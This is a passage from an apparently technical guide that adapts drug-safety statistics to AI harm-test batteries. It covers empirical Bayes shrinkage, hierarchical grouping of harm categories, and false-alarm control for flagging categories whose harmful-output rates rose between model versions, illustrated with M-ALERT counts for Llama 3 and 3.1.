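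DuMouchel introduced the empirical Bayes geometric mean, or EBGM, as a screening score. The documentation of openEBGM, the software that Canida and Ihrie describe, defines it as the antilog of the posterior mean of log λ. The EBGM is always a little lower than the ordinary mean because taking logs reduces the influence of very high ratios. EB05 is more cautious, so it is a natural choice for an alarm threshold.

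| Harmful outputs | Expected count | Qₙ | Posterior mean | EBGM | EB05 | EB05 under Gamma(2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 79% | 3.48 | 3.13 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16% | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

For the category with eight harmful outputs, the mixture gives a higher mean than the single gamma did (3.48 against 2.50) but a lower EB05. The raised component shrinks high counts less, which helps preserve real outliers. But the category still has a 21% chance of being ordinary, and this determines the lower end of the posterior. Testers who rank categories by EBGM can therefore reach different conclusions from those who rank by EB05, even when they use the same fit.

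A low score does not show that a category is safe. In one of Canida and Ihrie's examples, a vitamin product had one report of a heart test and a raw ratio of 3,356. Its EBGM was 2.63 and its EB05 was 0.52, but the 95th percentile was 16, so a strong association could not be ruled out.

### More flexible priors

The true harm ratios may not follow a gamma distribution or even a mixture of two. For example, a new model might have improved on most categories, stayed the same on a few and become much worse on two. Nonparametric methods let the counts determine more of the prior's shape.

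The Koenker-Mizera method replaces the gamma curve with a grid of possible harm ratios and finds the probabilities for those ratios that best fit the counts. The crude prior in the first section used a grid of two values. Fitting that grid to the 40 counts above would lower the probability of a ratio of 4 from 10% to 6%. A category with five harmful outputs would then have a 14% chance of a raised ratio, down from 22%. The search is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without stopping at a solution that isn't the best one, but the answer depends on the choice of grid.

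Efron's method also uses a grid, but it makes the probabilities follow a smooth curve built from splines and penalizes extreme shapes. The analyst has to choose the number of spline terms and the strength of the penalty. A third option, the general gamma mixture, starts with a hundred or more gamma components and uses a Dirichlet prior to push most of their shares to zero. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how many components remain, with lower values leaving fewer.

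*pvEBayes* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) tested that setting on simulated tables of 43 adverse events and seven drugs, with raised ratios in three cells. When those ratios were only 1.2, the lowest setting produced the largest errors, because a prior with few components tends to group weak signals with the ordinary cells. When the signals were stronger, the lowest setting produced the smallest errors, and the extra components at higher settings mostly added noise. Choosing the setting by AIC or BIC, two standard criteria that penalize model complexity, worked well across the simulations.

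Flexible priors can also produce implausibly narrow intervals. rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes* fits a general gamma mixture to a 315-cell table of reports on cholesterol drugs. One cell has ten reports of tendon discomfort where the expected count is 0.45, a raw ratio of about 22. Its posterior median is 23.203 and its 95th percentile is 23.207. A count of ten has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the data cannot support that precision. The narrow interval comes from a very narrow component of the fitted prior near 23.2. Another cell has no reports and an expected count of 0.01, and its 95th percentile is also 23.2.

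### Software

The openEBGM package fits DuMouchel's model. It can calculate expected counts from raw drug reports, but its fitting functions accept any list of observed and expected counts, so a tester can supply values of E from the comparison model. The pvEBayes package fits both DuMouchel's model and the more flexible ones, but its standard workflow starts from a table and estimates E from the reference row and column. A tester who knows the exposures should not estimate E this way, as the previous section explained. The ebpm package (*R package to fit the Empirical Bayes Poisson Means model*) may be simpler. It takes a list of counts and known exposures and offers several gamma-based priors.

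The five-parameter likelihood can have more than one peak, and a search that starts in the wrong place may stop at a lower one. openEBGM therefore tries several starting points and, by default, accepts an answer only if at least two searches agree. Canida and Ihrie warn that even a search that finishes without errors may not have found the best fit. Plotting the fitted prior helps because a component with an implausible mean or almost no width is easy to see.

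### What 40 categories can say about the prior

Drug safety statisticians developed these methods for much larger tables, and even thousands of cells may leave parts of the prior uncertain. The documentation for openEBGM (2026) fits the two-component prior to 13,441 product-event pairs and estimates the shape of the raised component as 3.78, with a 95% interval from 0 to 8.28. That component covers 4.8% of the pairs, or about 650. In a battery of 40 categories, the same share would be about two, and the tester would have to estimate both the shape and the rate of the raised component from them.

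The flexible priors are even less suitable. In the rOpenSci example, the setting with the best AIC leaves 18 gamma components. The AIC formula counts three parameters for each component, and the total of 54 is more than the number of categories in the battery.

A single gamma is the most that 40 categories can reasonably support, and it is still poorly determined. In the example above, the best fit was a = b = 2, but a 95% likelihood interval runs from about 0.85 to 7.2 for both parameters, with the prior mean staying at 1. The consequences for the category with eight harmful outputs are large:

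| Prior | Weight on raw ratio | Posterior mean | EB05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma(0.85, 0.85) | 70% | 3.11 | 1.61 |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 50% | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| Gamma(7.2, 7.2) | 22% | 1.65 | 1.02 |

The counts show that the categories differ, since the counts would be about 200 times less probable if every category had a ratio of exactly 1. But they don't show how much the categories differ, which determines the amount of shrinkage.

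Basic empirical Bayes is a plug-in method, meaning that it treats the best-fitting prior as exact, and statisticians have long objected to this. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, point out that many economic studies using it have only a moderate number of units, such as 108 firms or 75 nurse practitioners. They cite a result that the coverage error of plug-in intervals may shrink only at a logarithmic rate as units are added. If the error fell in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of categories, going from 40 categories to 1,600 would only halve it.

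The assumed shape of the prior can also be wrong. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that, for estimates with normal noise, the usual intervals may contain the true value much less often than they should when the true values are not normally distributed. It offers wider intervals that hold for any distribution. Flexible priors do not fully solve the problem. In simulations reported in *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019), Efron's plug-in method did extremely well under ideal conditions but could fail even in a fairly simple setting.

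*Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) notes that empirical Bayes intervals typically reach their stated coverage only on average across groups, so the interval for a particular category may be less reliable than the stated coverage suggests. For example, if the intervals in a battery of 40 categories always contained the true value for 38 of them and never did for the two worst, average coverage would still be 95%.

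### Allowing for an uncertain prior

A full Bayesian fit averages over the plausible values of a and b, as the first section described. *Experience Rating with Poisson Mixtures* (2010) applies a fully Bayesian gamma-Poisson model to a table of similar size, which records deaths in 72 occupational classes insured by a Norwegian company. The exposures in that model play the same role as the expected counts here.

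The result depends partly on the prior for the parameters. Tak and colleagues use a flat prior on 1/r, where r corresponds to b, and assume that the prior mean is known. With the mean fixed at 1, applying their prior to the 40 counts raises the posterior mean for the category with eight harmful outputs from 2.5 to about 2.6 and widens the 90% interval from 1.36–3.93 to about 1.3–4.3. The change is modest given how poorly the data determine b. Some plausible priors shrink the estimate more than Gamma(2, 2) and others shrink it less, so their effects on the lower limit partly cancel.

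Other conclusions may change more. When Ignatiadis and Kankanala compared US neighborhoods by economic mobility, the full Bayesian and plug-in methods gave similar estimates, but the full Bayesian posterior showed much more uncertainty in the neighborhoods' rankings. A tester deciding which three categories to investigate first has a similar ranking problem.

For Poisson counts, the method of Tak and colleagues is safe only if at least two groups have a nonzero count. A battery that finds very few harms might not meet this condition, and the tester then needs a more informative prior. Tak and colleagues also recommend a binomial model when the Poisson distribution is an approximation and the exposures are known whole numbers, as they are in a harm battery. At harm rates near 0.2%, the two models give nearly the same answers, but their binomial software can also estimate the prior mean.

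Their software can check the intervals by drawing new group rates from the fitted prior, simulating counts from them, fitting the model again and recording how often the intervals contain the simulated rates. For a harm battery, this would show whether 40 categories with these expected counts are enough for the method to work as intended. It can't detect a badly chosen prior shape, because the simulated data come from the same model. The tester can check for that by simulating harm ratios from a different distribution, for example with 38 categories at 1 and two at 5.

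Results from past models can help estimate the prior. Five earlier comparisons between successive models, each on 40 categories, would provide 200 harm ratios. If their counts were distributed like those in the example, the likelihood interval for a and b would narrow from 0.85–7.2 to about 1.3–3.2, and the posterior mean for the category with eight harmful outputs would lie between about 2.2 and 2.8. Past data could also fix the two components of DuMouchel's prior, so that only the share w would have to be estimated from the new battery.

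The 200 ratios may contain less information than 200 independent ratios would, because the same category can be troublesome in release after release. Past releases may also not predict the next one well. If the earlier models were minor updates, their harm ratios will cluster tightly around 1, and a prior fitted to them will shrink estimates too much when a developer changes its training method. One precaution is to give the old data less weight, for example by dividing a and b by 2, which keeps the prior mean and doubles the variance.

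Whichever prior the tester chooses, repeating the calculation with others takes only a few minutes. In the table of three priors above, the EB05 of the category with eight harmful outputs is above 1 in every row, though barely in the last. The evidence that this category's harm rate has risen therefore holds across a wide range of priors, but a claim that the rate has doubled would not.

The tester should also refit the prior without the category in question, because a high count widens the prior and so reduces its own shrinkage. Leaving out the category with eight harmful outputs changes the fitted prior to about Gamma(2.6, 2.8). The category's posterior mean then falls from 2.50 to 2.21, and its EB05 falls from 1.36 to 1.22.

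## Grouping related harms in a hierarchical model

The gamma-Poisson model treats all the categories in a battery alike, so a high count for cannabis prompts influences the estimate for tax fraud as much as the estimate for tobacco. Testers often know that some harms are related, and may expect two to rise together because the same change in training affects both. A hierarchical model can use this knowledge by shrinking each harm's estimate mainly toward the rates of related harms.

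*Discussion of “Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues”* (Berry, 2012) gives a medical example. If a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, the evidence for each effect is stronger than it would be alone. If only nausea increases, the evidence for that effect is weaker.

The crude prior from the first section can show how large this effect might be. It gave every category a 10% chance of a harm ratio of 4 and otherwise a ratio of 1. Suppose instead that categories come in groups of four, and that a change in training has affected one group in ten. In an affected group, each category has a 55% chance of a ratio of 4. In any other group the chance is 5%, so the overall chance is still 10%. The table shows the results for a category with five harmful outputs where the tester expected two. Without groups, its probability of a ratio of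 4 was 22%.

| Harmful outputs in each of the three related categories | Probability that this category has a ratio of 4 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 71% |

The probability changes much less when the evidence is strong. If the category has eight harmful outputs and its three related categories have two each, the probability falls only from 95% to 91%.

### Event, body system and trial

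Clinical trials record many types of adverse event, which doctors sort by body system. Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*, built a model with three levels: the type of event, the body system and the whole trial. The estimate for each type of event can draw on data from any other type, but it usually draws more on types in the same body system.

Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, sets out the equations. For event j in body system b, the numbers of affected patients in the control and treatment groups follow binomial distributions with probabilities c and t. The model works with log odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

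log odds of c = γ_bj

log odds of t = γ_bj + θ_bj

The treatment effect θ is therefore the log of an odds ratio. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates, which is the harm ratio in a battery. The prior for the effect is

θ_bj = 0 with probability π_b, and otherwise θ_bj ~ N(μ_b, σ_b²)

Each body system has its own mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b. These come from distributions that all body systems share, which is how information passes between systems.

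In a harm battery, the old model replaces the control group and the new model replaces the treatment group. Harm categories replace events, and groups of categories replace body systems. Xia, Ma and Carlin, in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals*, extend the approach to Poisson rates, which suits categories with different exposures.

The prior has a point mass at no effect, meaning it puts probability π_b on an effect of exactly zero, whereas a smooth prior spreads all its probability over increases and decreases of various sizes. Carragher tested both versions on 500 simulated trials with 450 patients in each group. The trials had about 45 types of event, and the treatment raised the rate of nine of them. Carragher flagged an event when its posterior probability passed 95%.

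| Method | False flags per trial | Raised events missed per trial, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three levels with point mass | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Three levels without point mass | 1.16 | 0.02 |
| Separate tests, no adjustment | 1.36 | 0.25 |

Without the point mass, the grouped model produced nearly as many false flags as separate tests did, but it missed almost no real increases. Adding the point mass removed almost all the false flags but made the model miss more real increases. Carragher notes that the 95% threshold was arbitrary and that a different one would have changed these results. The simulation also favored grouped methods, because seven of the nine raised events made up an entire body system. When Carragher simulated unrelated events, the methods differed less.

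A point mass makes sense for a drug with no biological route to a particular side effect. It is harder to defend for a new AI model, since retraining probably changes the harm rate in every category at least slightly. It may still be a good approximation if most of those changes are too small for the battery to detect, but the simulation suggests that it will somewhat reduce sensitivity to moderate increases.

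Testers can fit both versions with an R package that Carragher describes in *Methods for Detecting Safety Signals in Clinical Trials Using Body-Systems*. The package's main function for fitting the version without the point mass returns draws from the posterior without checking that the simulation has converged, so testers have to check convergence separately.

### DuMouchel's regression model

DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, takes a similar approach but has no point mass. The analyst chooses one set of medically related problems, which DuMouchel calls issues. The model then fits the same regression to each issue and lets the coefficients borrow from each other. For patients in group i, who share the same characteristics and treatment, the log odds of issue k are

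α_0k + Σ_g X_ig α_gk + T_i (β_0k + Σ_g X_ig β_gk)

Here T_i is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and X_ig is 1 for patients in subgroup g, such as women or people over 75. The α terms describe the risk without the drug. The coefficient β_0k is the drug's overall effect on issue k, and β_gk is the difference between that effect and the effect in subgroup g. For a harm battery, the subgroups could be languages or styles of attack.

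The priors link the issues together:

α_gk ~ N(A_g, σ_A²)

β_0k ~ N(B_0, σ_0²)

β_gk ~ N(B_g, σ_B²)

B_g ~ N(0, τ²)

The most important of the four standard deviations is σ_0, which measures how much the drug's effect differs between issues. If σ_0 is near zero, all the issues have almost the same odds ratio, and the estimate for each issue depends heavily on data from the others. If it is large, the model estimates each issue almost separately.

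The common effect B_0 has a flat prior, so the model does not pull it toward zero, but the subgroup differences B_g have a prior centered on zero. DuMouchel wanted to keep the model as sensitive as possible to overall safety effects, while a search through many subgroups needs more protection from false alarms. Berry and Berry's point mass, by contrast, pulls overall effects toward zero.

DuMouchel gives each of the four standard deviations a uniform prior between 0 and 1.5 and averages the results over 33 combinations of values, giving more weight to combinations that fit the data better. The upper limit of 1.5 is generous, because a standard deviation that large implies that about a third of odds ratios would lie outside the range from 0.22 to 4.5.

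The calculation also assumes that different issues in the same patient are independent once the model accounts for treatment and subgroup. This is doubtful for thirst and dry mouth. The assumption is more plausible in a harm battery, where each prompt usually belongs to one category, unless testers reuse a jailbreak template across several categories.

### How borrowing can raise an alarm

DuMouchel applied the model to eight pooled studies with 5,752 patients, of whom 3,110 received the drug. The ten issues all related to dehydration or kidney function. Five of them are shown here, with intervals calculated separately for each issue:

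| Issue | Treated patients affected | Other patients affected | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirst | 543 | 66 | 7.5–12.6 |
| High blood potassium | 218 | 162 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Excessive drinking | 49 | 4 | 4.2–29.3 |
| Increased urine output | 13 | 1 | 1.7–48.8 |
| Anuria | 8 | 0 | 1.0–295.4 |

Anuria, in which the body produces almost no urine, is the most serious and rarest issue in the table. All eight cases were in treated patients, but DuMouchel found no significant effect with a regression that adjusted for patient characteristics and barely shrank the estimates. When the model shared information across issues, the estimate for anuria fell toward the common odds ratio of about 4.4, and its interval became much narrower, with a lower limit above 1.

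A simplified calculation from the published figures shows how this happens. The raw interval for anuria implies an odds ratio of about 17, with a standard error of 1.45 on the log scale. The common odds ratio is 4.4, and the effects of individual issues vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.76 on the log scale. Weighting anuria's data and the common odds ratio by the inverse of their variances gives anuria's data 22% of the weight. The estimate for anuria falls to about 5.9, and its 95% interval narrows from 1.0–295 to about 1.5–24. The lower limit rises because the uncertainty shrinks by enough to outweigh the drop in the estimate.

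Borrowing can therefore create an alarm as well as suppress one. In the same example, an eleventh issue in the group with no data of its own would have an estimated odds ratio of 4.4, with a 90% interval of about 1.2–17. An alarm rule based only on whether this interval excludes 1 would flag the issue without a single case. A tester who flags a small harm category should therefore report how much of the evidence comes from that category and how much from related categories.

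Some intervals narrowed, but those for thirst and high blood potassium widened. This happened because these issues already had plenty of data and gained little from borrowing, and because the model also had to estimate subgroup differences that the simpler regression had set to zero.

### The simulations

DuMouchel then simulated 2,000 datasets with the same mix of patients, 250 in each of eight settings. For the drug's effects on individual issues, the root mean squared error on the log odds scale was 0.466 with borrowing and 1.066 without shrinkage, so a typical estimate of the odds ratio was wrong by a factor of about 1.6 with borrowing and 2.9 without it. The 90% intervals contained the true effect about 87% of the time with borrowing and 53.8% of the time without it.

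These results probably exaggerate the benefit. DuMouchel generated the data from the same model that he then fitted, and he acknowledges that the model's good performance should not be surprising. The simpler regression also assumed that the drug had the same effect in every subgroup, while the simulated effects differed between subgroups, and this mismatch must explain some of its poor coverage.

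The errors were also larger for rare issues, with a root mean squared error of 0.62 for the five rarest and 0.31 for the five most frequent. DuMouchel describes accuracy as roughly the same for rare and frequent issues, which is true of coverage but not of root mean squared error. The estimates for rare issues also drew on data from the frequent ones, and DuMouchel expects that estimates would vary much more if all the issues were rare. A battery in which every category has only one or two harmful outputs would be in that position.

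When the average effects were zero, 9% of the 90% intervals lay entirely above the true effect, instead of the intended 5%. Errors in this direction would lead to false alarms, although the 9% is not exactly a false alarm rate, because individual effects still varied around zero. Testers should therefore run their own simulations before relying on the stated level of the intervals.

The simulations were more encouraging about searches through many subgroups. In each dataset, DuMouchel picked the most significant of 80 or 160 subgroup differences and compared its estimate with the true difference. Picking the most extreme result usually leads to an overestimate, but here the average bias was only 0.004 on a scale where the true differences averaged 0.976. A tester who searches for the worst combination of category and language would get the same protection, provided the priors are about right.

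### Objections to borrowing between issues

Evans (2012), in *An Answer to Multiple Problems with Analysis of Data on Harms?*, welcomes the method but notes that all ten issues were already significant on their own. Borrowing changed little except for anuria. Such consistent effects may be rare elsewhere, so the example is weak evidence about groups where one issue has increased and the others have not. Evans also warns that an analyst who chooses the group after seeing the data could reach whatever conclusion they or their sponsor wanted.

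McEvoy and Tiwari (2012), in *Discussion of “Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues”*, point out that frequent issues have the most influence on the common effect because their estimates are precise. If a group contains one rare, severe issue and several frequent, mild ones, the mild issues will largely determine the estimate for the severe one. This problem matters even more in an AI harm battery, where a model's handling of rude jokes could determine its estimated rate of serious threats.

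McEvoy and Tiwari, who worked at the FDA, also refitted the model using a long random simulation. Their estimates were almost identical to DuMouchel's, but his standard errors were smaller, which suggests that his approximation makes intervals slightly too narrow. They would also have added a separate level to the model for the eight studies. Three of the studies gave the drug to about three patients for every one in the comparison group, while the others split patients more evenly. Pooling studies like these can distort the comparison if patients' risk differs between studies. Testers can avoid this problem by running the old and new models on the same prompts.

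In his reply, *Rejoinder*, DuMouchel (2012) agrees with all these comments. He accepts that borrowing may not help if the issues are not exchangeable, and could even add variability. He recommends that analysts choose issues before looking at the data, because selecting those with high odds ratios would make the issues look more alike than they are. The estimated variances would then be too small, and the model would borrow too much. He also advises against searching through dozens of patient characteristics for the best few, and suggests using one to five that have some prior justification.

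### Ratios and absolute rates

Borrowing information across issues makes more sense for ratios to a baseline than for absolute rates, as discussed in the second section. DuMouchel's model follows the same principle. It shares information about the drug's effects across issues but estimates each issue's baseline frequency separately.

In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) used the M-ALERT benchmark to test language models on about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages, sorted into 32 harm categories and six broader groups. In English, Meta's Llama 3 responded unsafely to 54% of propaganda prompts and to none of the suicide prompts, so moving those two rates toward a common mean would make little sense.

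However, a category that already fails 54% of the time cannot have a harm ratio above 1.9, so it would not be exchangeable with a category that fails 0.2% of the time. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, which is one reason to use a logistic model for a battery that includes some very frequent failures.

### Ways to decide which harms are related

The simplest choice is to fix the groups in advance. Most methods for clinical trials do this, according to a review of 18 of them by de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*. They found general agreement that analysts should assign events to groups before the analysis, but also that the results are sensitive to the assignment and that a signal loses strength when it is the only one in its group. They knew of no independent evaluation for several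 of the methods.

M-ALERT's six groups or AILuminate's three classes would be natural starting points for a battery. But these groups are based on subject matter, and harms with similar subjects may have different causes. For example, if a model becomes worse at resisting role-play attacks, its results may worsen together on unrelated topics that testers probe with role-play. One method in the review avoids strict groups by letting the analyst define any two events as neighbors and set how strongly they influence each other.

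Another option is to use category-level predictors. Suppose the tester knows that the developer changed the training data on drugs and self-harm. The gamma-Poisson model can give those categories a different prior mean, m, so that the prior becomes Gamma(bm, b) and the posterior mean becomes

(bm + n) / (b + E)

With b = 2, a category with five harmful outputs and an expected count of 2 has a posterior mean of 1.75 if m is 1 and 2.25 if m is 2. The tester should estimate m from the data, so that a mistaken expectation has little effect. But if only four of 40 categories have the predictor, that estimate will be very uncertain.

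Predictors can also determine the groups. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes patient cohorts with similar characteristics more likely to share a cluster, and averages over many possible clusterings. The method groups cohorts of patients, not types of event, but testers could group harm categories by their characteristics in the same way. They would have to decide how much weight to give each characteristic. Yuan and colleagues give the most influential one a weight of 10 and set the other weights by judgment.

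A third approach replaces groups with degrees of similarity. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, use medical vocabularies to give each pair of adverse event terms a similarity score between 0 and 1. For each drug and event, they build a prior from other events reported with the same drug, excluding those with a similarity of 0.3 or less. In the simplest version, its mean is

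Σ (sᵢ/vᵢ) ICᵢ / Σ (sᵢ/vᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity of event i, ICᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of its observed-to-expected ratio, and vᵢ is the variance of that estimate. If two related events have equally precise estimates, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 and ratios of 2 and 1, the mean corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6. Equal weights would give 1.4.

They mix this prior with a vague one centered on no effect. The first prior's weight starts at the event's highest similarity score with any related event, and falls if the event's own data disagree with that prior. An event with no close relatives therefore borrows little from other events.

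Haguinet and colleagues at the drug company GSK tested the method on US reports for 69 drugs from 2015 to 2019. They counted a detection as correct if it came before the side effect appeared on the drug's label. Youden's index, in the last column, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No borrowing between events | 50.1% | 74.9% | 0.250 |
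| Fixed medical groups | 55.6% | 66.9% | 0.225 |
| Similarity scores | 57.0% | 67.6% | 0.246 |

Similarity scores did better than fixed groups on every measure. One example was meningitis, where the fixed group included pneumonia and common colds, which diluted the signal. Similarity scores instead gave the most weight to bacterial and aseptic meningitis. For mouth ulcers, they led to detection five quarters earlier than the fixed group did, and about two and a half years earlier than no borrowing. (The paper presents these as examples of the method's benefits, so they may not be typical.)

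The advantage over no borrowing is less clear. Using similarity scores detected 165 side effects that the method without borrowing missed, and missed only three that it found. Detection came five months earlier on average, although this figure includes an assumed date for side effects that one of the methods never detected. But the published precision figures imply about 1,750 more false alarms. Only about one in 12 of the extra flags was correct, compared with about one in six of the flags raised without borrowing. Lowering the threshold of the method without borrowing would also have found more side effects and raised more false alarms.

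A fairer comparison uses stricter thresholds for both methods. When Haguinet and colleagues required the lower limit of the observed-to-expected ratio to exceed 2, Youden's index was 0.191 with similarity scores and 0.181 without borrowing. The improvement is small, and they chose the settings using the same data they used to measure performance.

A tester could score the similarity of harm categories by comparing the text of their definitions or prompts. This would be easy, but categories with similar wording may have different safeguards. Similarity in past test results would be more relevant if enough comparisons between successive models were available.

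### Do harm rates move together?

M-ALERT allows a rough check. Friedrich and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, on the same prompts, with an automated grader. Their published percentages imply these numbers of harmful outputs in English:

| Group | Category | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Raw harm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substances | Alcohol | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
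| Substances | Cannabis | 15 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Substances | Drugs | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Substances | Tobacco | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Substances | Other | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Crime | Cybercrime | 1 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Crime | Injury | 11 | 32 | 2.9 |
| Crime | Kidnapping | 0 | 3 | undefined |
| Crime | Privacy | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Crime | Theft | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Crime | Other | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Crime | Propaganda | 555 | 466 | 0.84 |
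| Weapons | All five categories | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The substance categories seem to have risen together. Their combined count rose from 24 to 54, a ratio of 2.25, and the differences between the five ratios are no larger than chance would produce. Even the ratio of 10 is compatible with a true ratio of 2.25, because the old model's count was only one. Weapons show no overall change, although four harmful outputs from each model are too few to rule out a doubling.

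The crime group illustrates McEvoy and Tiwari's problem. Excluding propaganda, harmful outputs in the six crime categories in the table rose from 17 to 58, a ratio of 3.4. Propaganda fell slightly, but it had so many harmful outputs that the group's total also fell, from 572 to 524. A tester who pooled the group would conclude that the new model was slightly safer on crime.

Language made a large difference too. Averaged over all 32 categories, the harmful rate rose from 2.2% to 2.8% in English but fell from 4.1% to 0.9% in Spanish. The rates in German, French and Italian also fell. But the Spanish rate for kidnapping rose from 3.5% to 13.4%. A model that pooled data only across categories in Spanish, or only across languages, could easily underestimate an increase like this. DuMouchel's normal priors add to the risk because they allow for few outliers.

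This is one comparison between two small models from 2024, and some of these ratios depend on one or two outputs. In the wider M-ALERT results, many models did badly in some categories, including cannabis and propaganda, and Aya 23 did badly in nearly every category. But these results are absolute rates, and a category that is difficult for every model won't necessarily get worse in a new version. To learn which harm ratios move together, developers would need to compare many pairs of successive models on the same battery.

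### Checking the groups

The first check is whether harm ratios vary less within groups than across the whole battery. In the previous section's example, the harm ratios had a variance of 0.5, so for a category with an expected count of 2, the category's own ratio got half the weight. If the variance within its group were only 0.2, around a group mean of 1, the matching gamma prior would have b = 1/0.2 = 5, and the category's own ratio would get a weight of 2/7, or 29%. If grouping does not reduce the variance, it adds complexity without a reason to borrow more from other categories.

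A small group cannot provide a precise estimate of its own variance. In DuMouchel's simulations with five or ten issues, the estimate of σ_0 was typically wrong by about 27%, even with thousands of patients and several frequent issues. For 40 harm categories in eight groups of five, estimating one within-group variance for the whole battery is probably better than estimating eight separate ones.

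The tester should then refit the model with one category left out at a time. In the Llama comparison, leaving out propaganda changes the combined ratio for the crime categories from 0.92 to 3.4, so the other crime categories should not borrow from propaganda. A hierarchical model would be less misleading than the combined count, because such a large disagreement would increase the estimated variance and weaken the borrowing. But with only two or three other categories, the disagreement might be harder to detect. Leaving out each category also shows how well the rest of its group predicts it. If 90% prediction intervals based on the rest of the group often miss the actual counts, the model is borrowing too much.

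Testers can also repeat the analysis with different groupings, such as by subject, by style of attack and with no groups, and can shuffle the categories among groups of the same sizes a few hundred times. If the real groups don't predict left-out counts better than most of the shuffled ones, there is little evidence that they are useful. To avoid the problem that Evans describes, testers should choose the main grouping before running the new model and report the alternatives alongside it.

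DuMouchel recommends always comparing the results with estimates that have almost no shrinkage. For a flagged category, the tester can add a third calculation that predicts its harm ratio using only the outputs from related categories. If that prediction is already high enough to raise the flag, the evidence is about the group, and the tester needs more prompts from the category itself to tell whether it shares the problem.

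## Setting an alarm rule and measuring its false alarms

A tester who has shrunken harm ratios still needs an alarm rule to decide which categories to investigate. The rule's apparent performance depends partly on how the tester counts its mistakes.

### Measures of error

Suppose a rule flags R categories and V of those flags are false alarms. The number of false alarms per battery is the average of V. The familywise error rate is the chance that V is at least one. The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, counted as zero when the rule flags nothing. Sensitivity is the share of truly raised categories that the rule flags.

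The table shows these measures for the example battery, which has 40 categories with an expected count of 2 each. The second and third columns give results if every true harm ratio is 1. The last column gives results if the rate has tripled in four categories and stayed the same in the other 36.

| Harmful outputs needed for a flag | False alarms per battery | Chance of at least one | Sensitivity to a tripled rate | False discovery rate with four tripled |
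| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.1 | 89% | 71% | 36% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 49% | 55% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.18 | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 4% | 26% | 2% |

The false discovery rate depends on how many categories have really changed. With a cutoff of six, it is 18% if four categories have tripled. If no category has changed, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 49%.

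Sensitivity can also be measured in more than one way. With a cutoff of seven, the rule has a 39% chance of flagging any given tripled category, an 86% chance of flagging at least one of the four, and a 2% chance of flagging all four. Lee (2023), in *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting*, calls the last two disjunctive and conjunctive power. Disjunctive power may be enough if one confirmed problem would stop the release, but a developer who plans to fix the flagged categories and then release the model needs something closer to conjunctive power.

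### Corrections based on p-values

The traditional way to limit false alarms uses a p-value for each category, which is the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true ratio is 1. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable familywise error rate by the number of categories. With a 5% limit and 40 categories, a category's p-value must be below 0.125% to raise an alarm. The p-value is 0.45% for seven harmful outputs and 0.11% for eight, so an alarm requires at least eight.

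Some drug safety methods set a similar cutoff by simulation. The likelihood ratio tests that Tan and colleagues review simulate a drug's reports many times with no real signals, each time recording the largest test statistic across all adverse events. Simulating the example battery in the same way and recording the largest of its 40 counts also gives a cutoff of eight, because the largest count is seven or lower in about 96% of simulated batteries.

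The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most iα/m, and flags that category and all those ranked above it. Here α is the target rate. In the battery used earlier to fit the prior, the four highest counts were 8, 7, 6 and 5. With a target of 10%, the calculation is as follows:

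| Rank | Harmful outputs | p-value | Limit (i × 10% / 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.66% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 5 | 5.27% | 1.00% |

No later category meets its limit either, so the procedure flags the top two. With a target of 5%, it would flag only the first.

Bogdan, Ghosh and Tokdar (2008), in *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules*, explain that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target when the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence. Its actual rate is the target multiplied by the share of categories with no real increase, so it is stricter than necessary when many categories have increased. Neither this procedure nor Bonferroni borrows strength across categories, since each p-value depends only on the category's own count.

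### Rules based on the posterior

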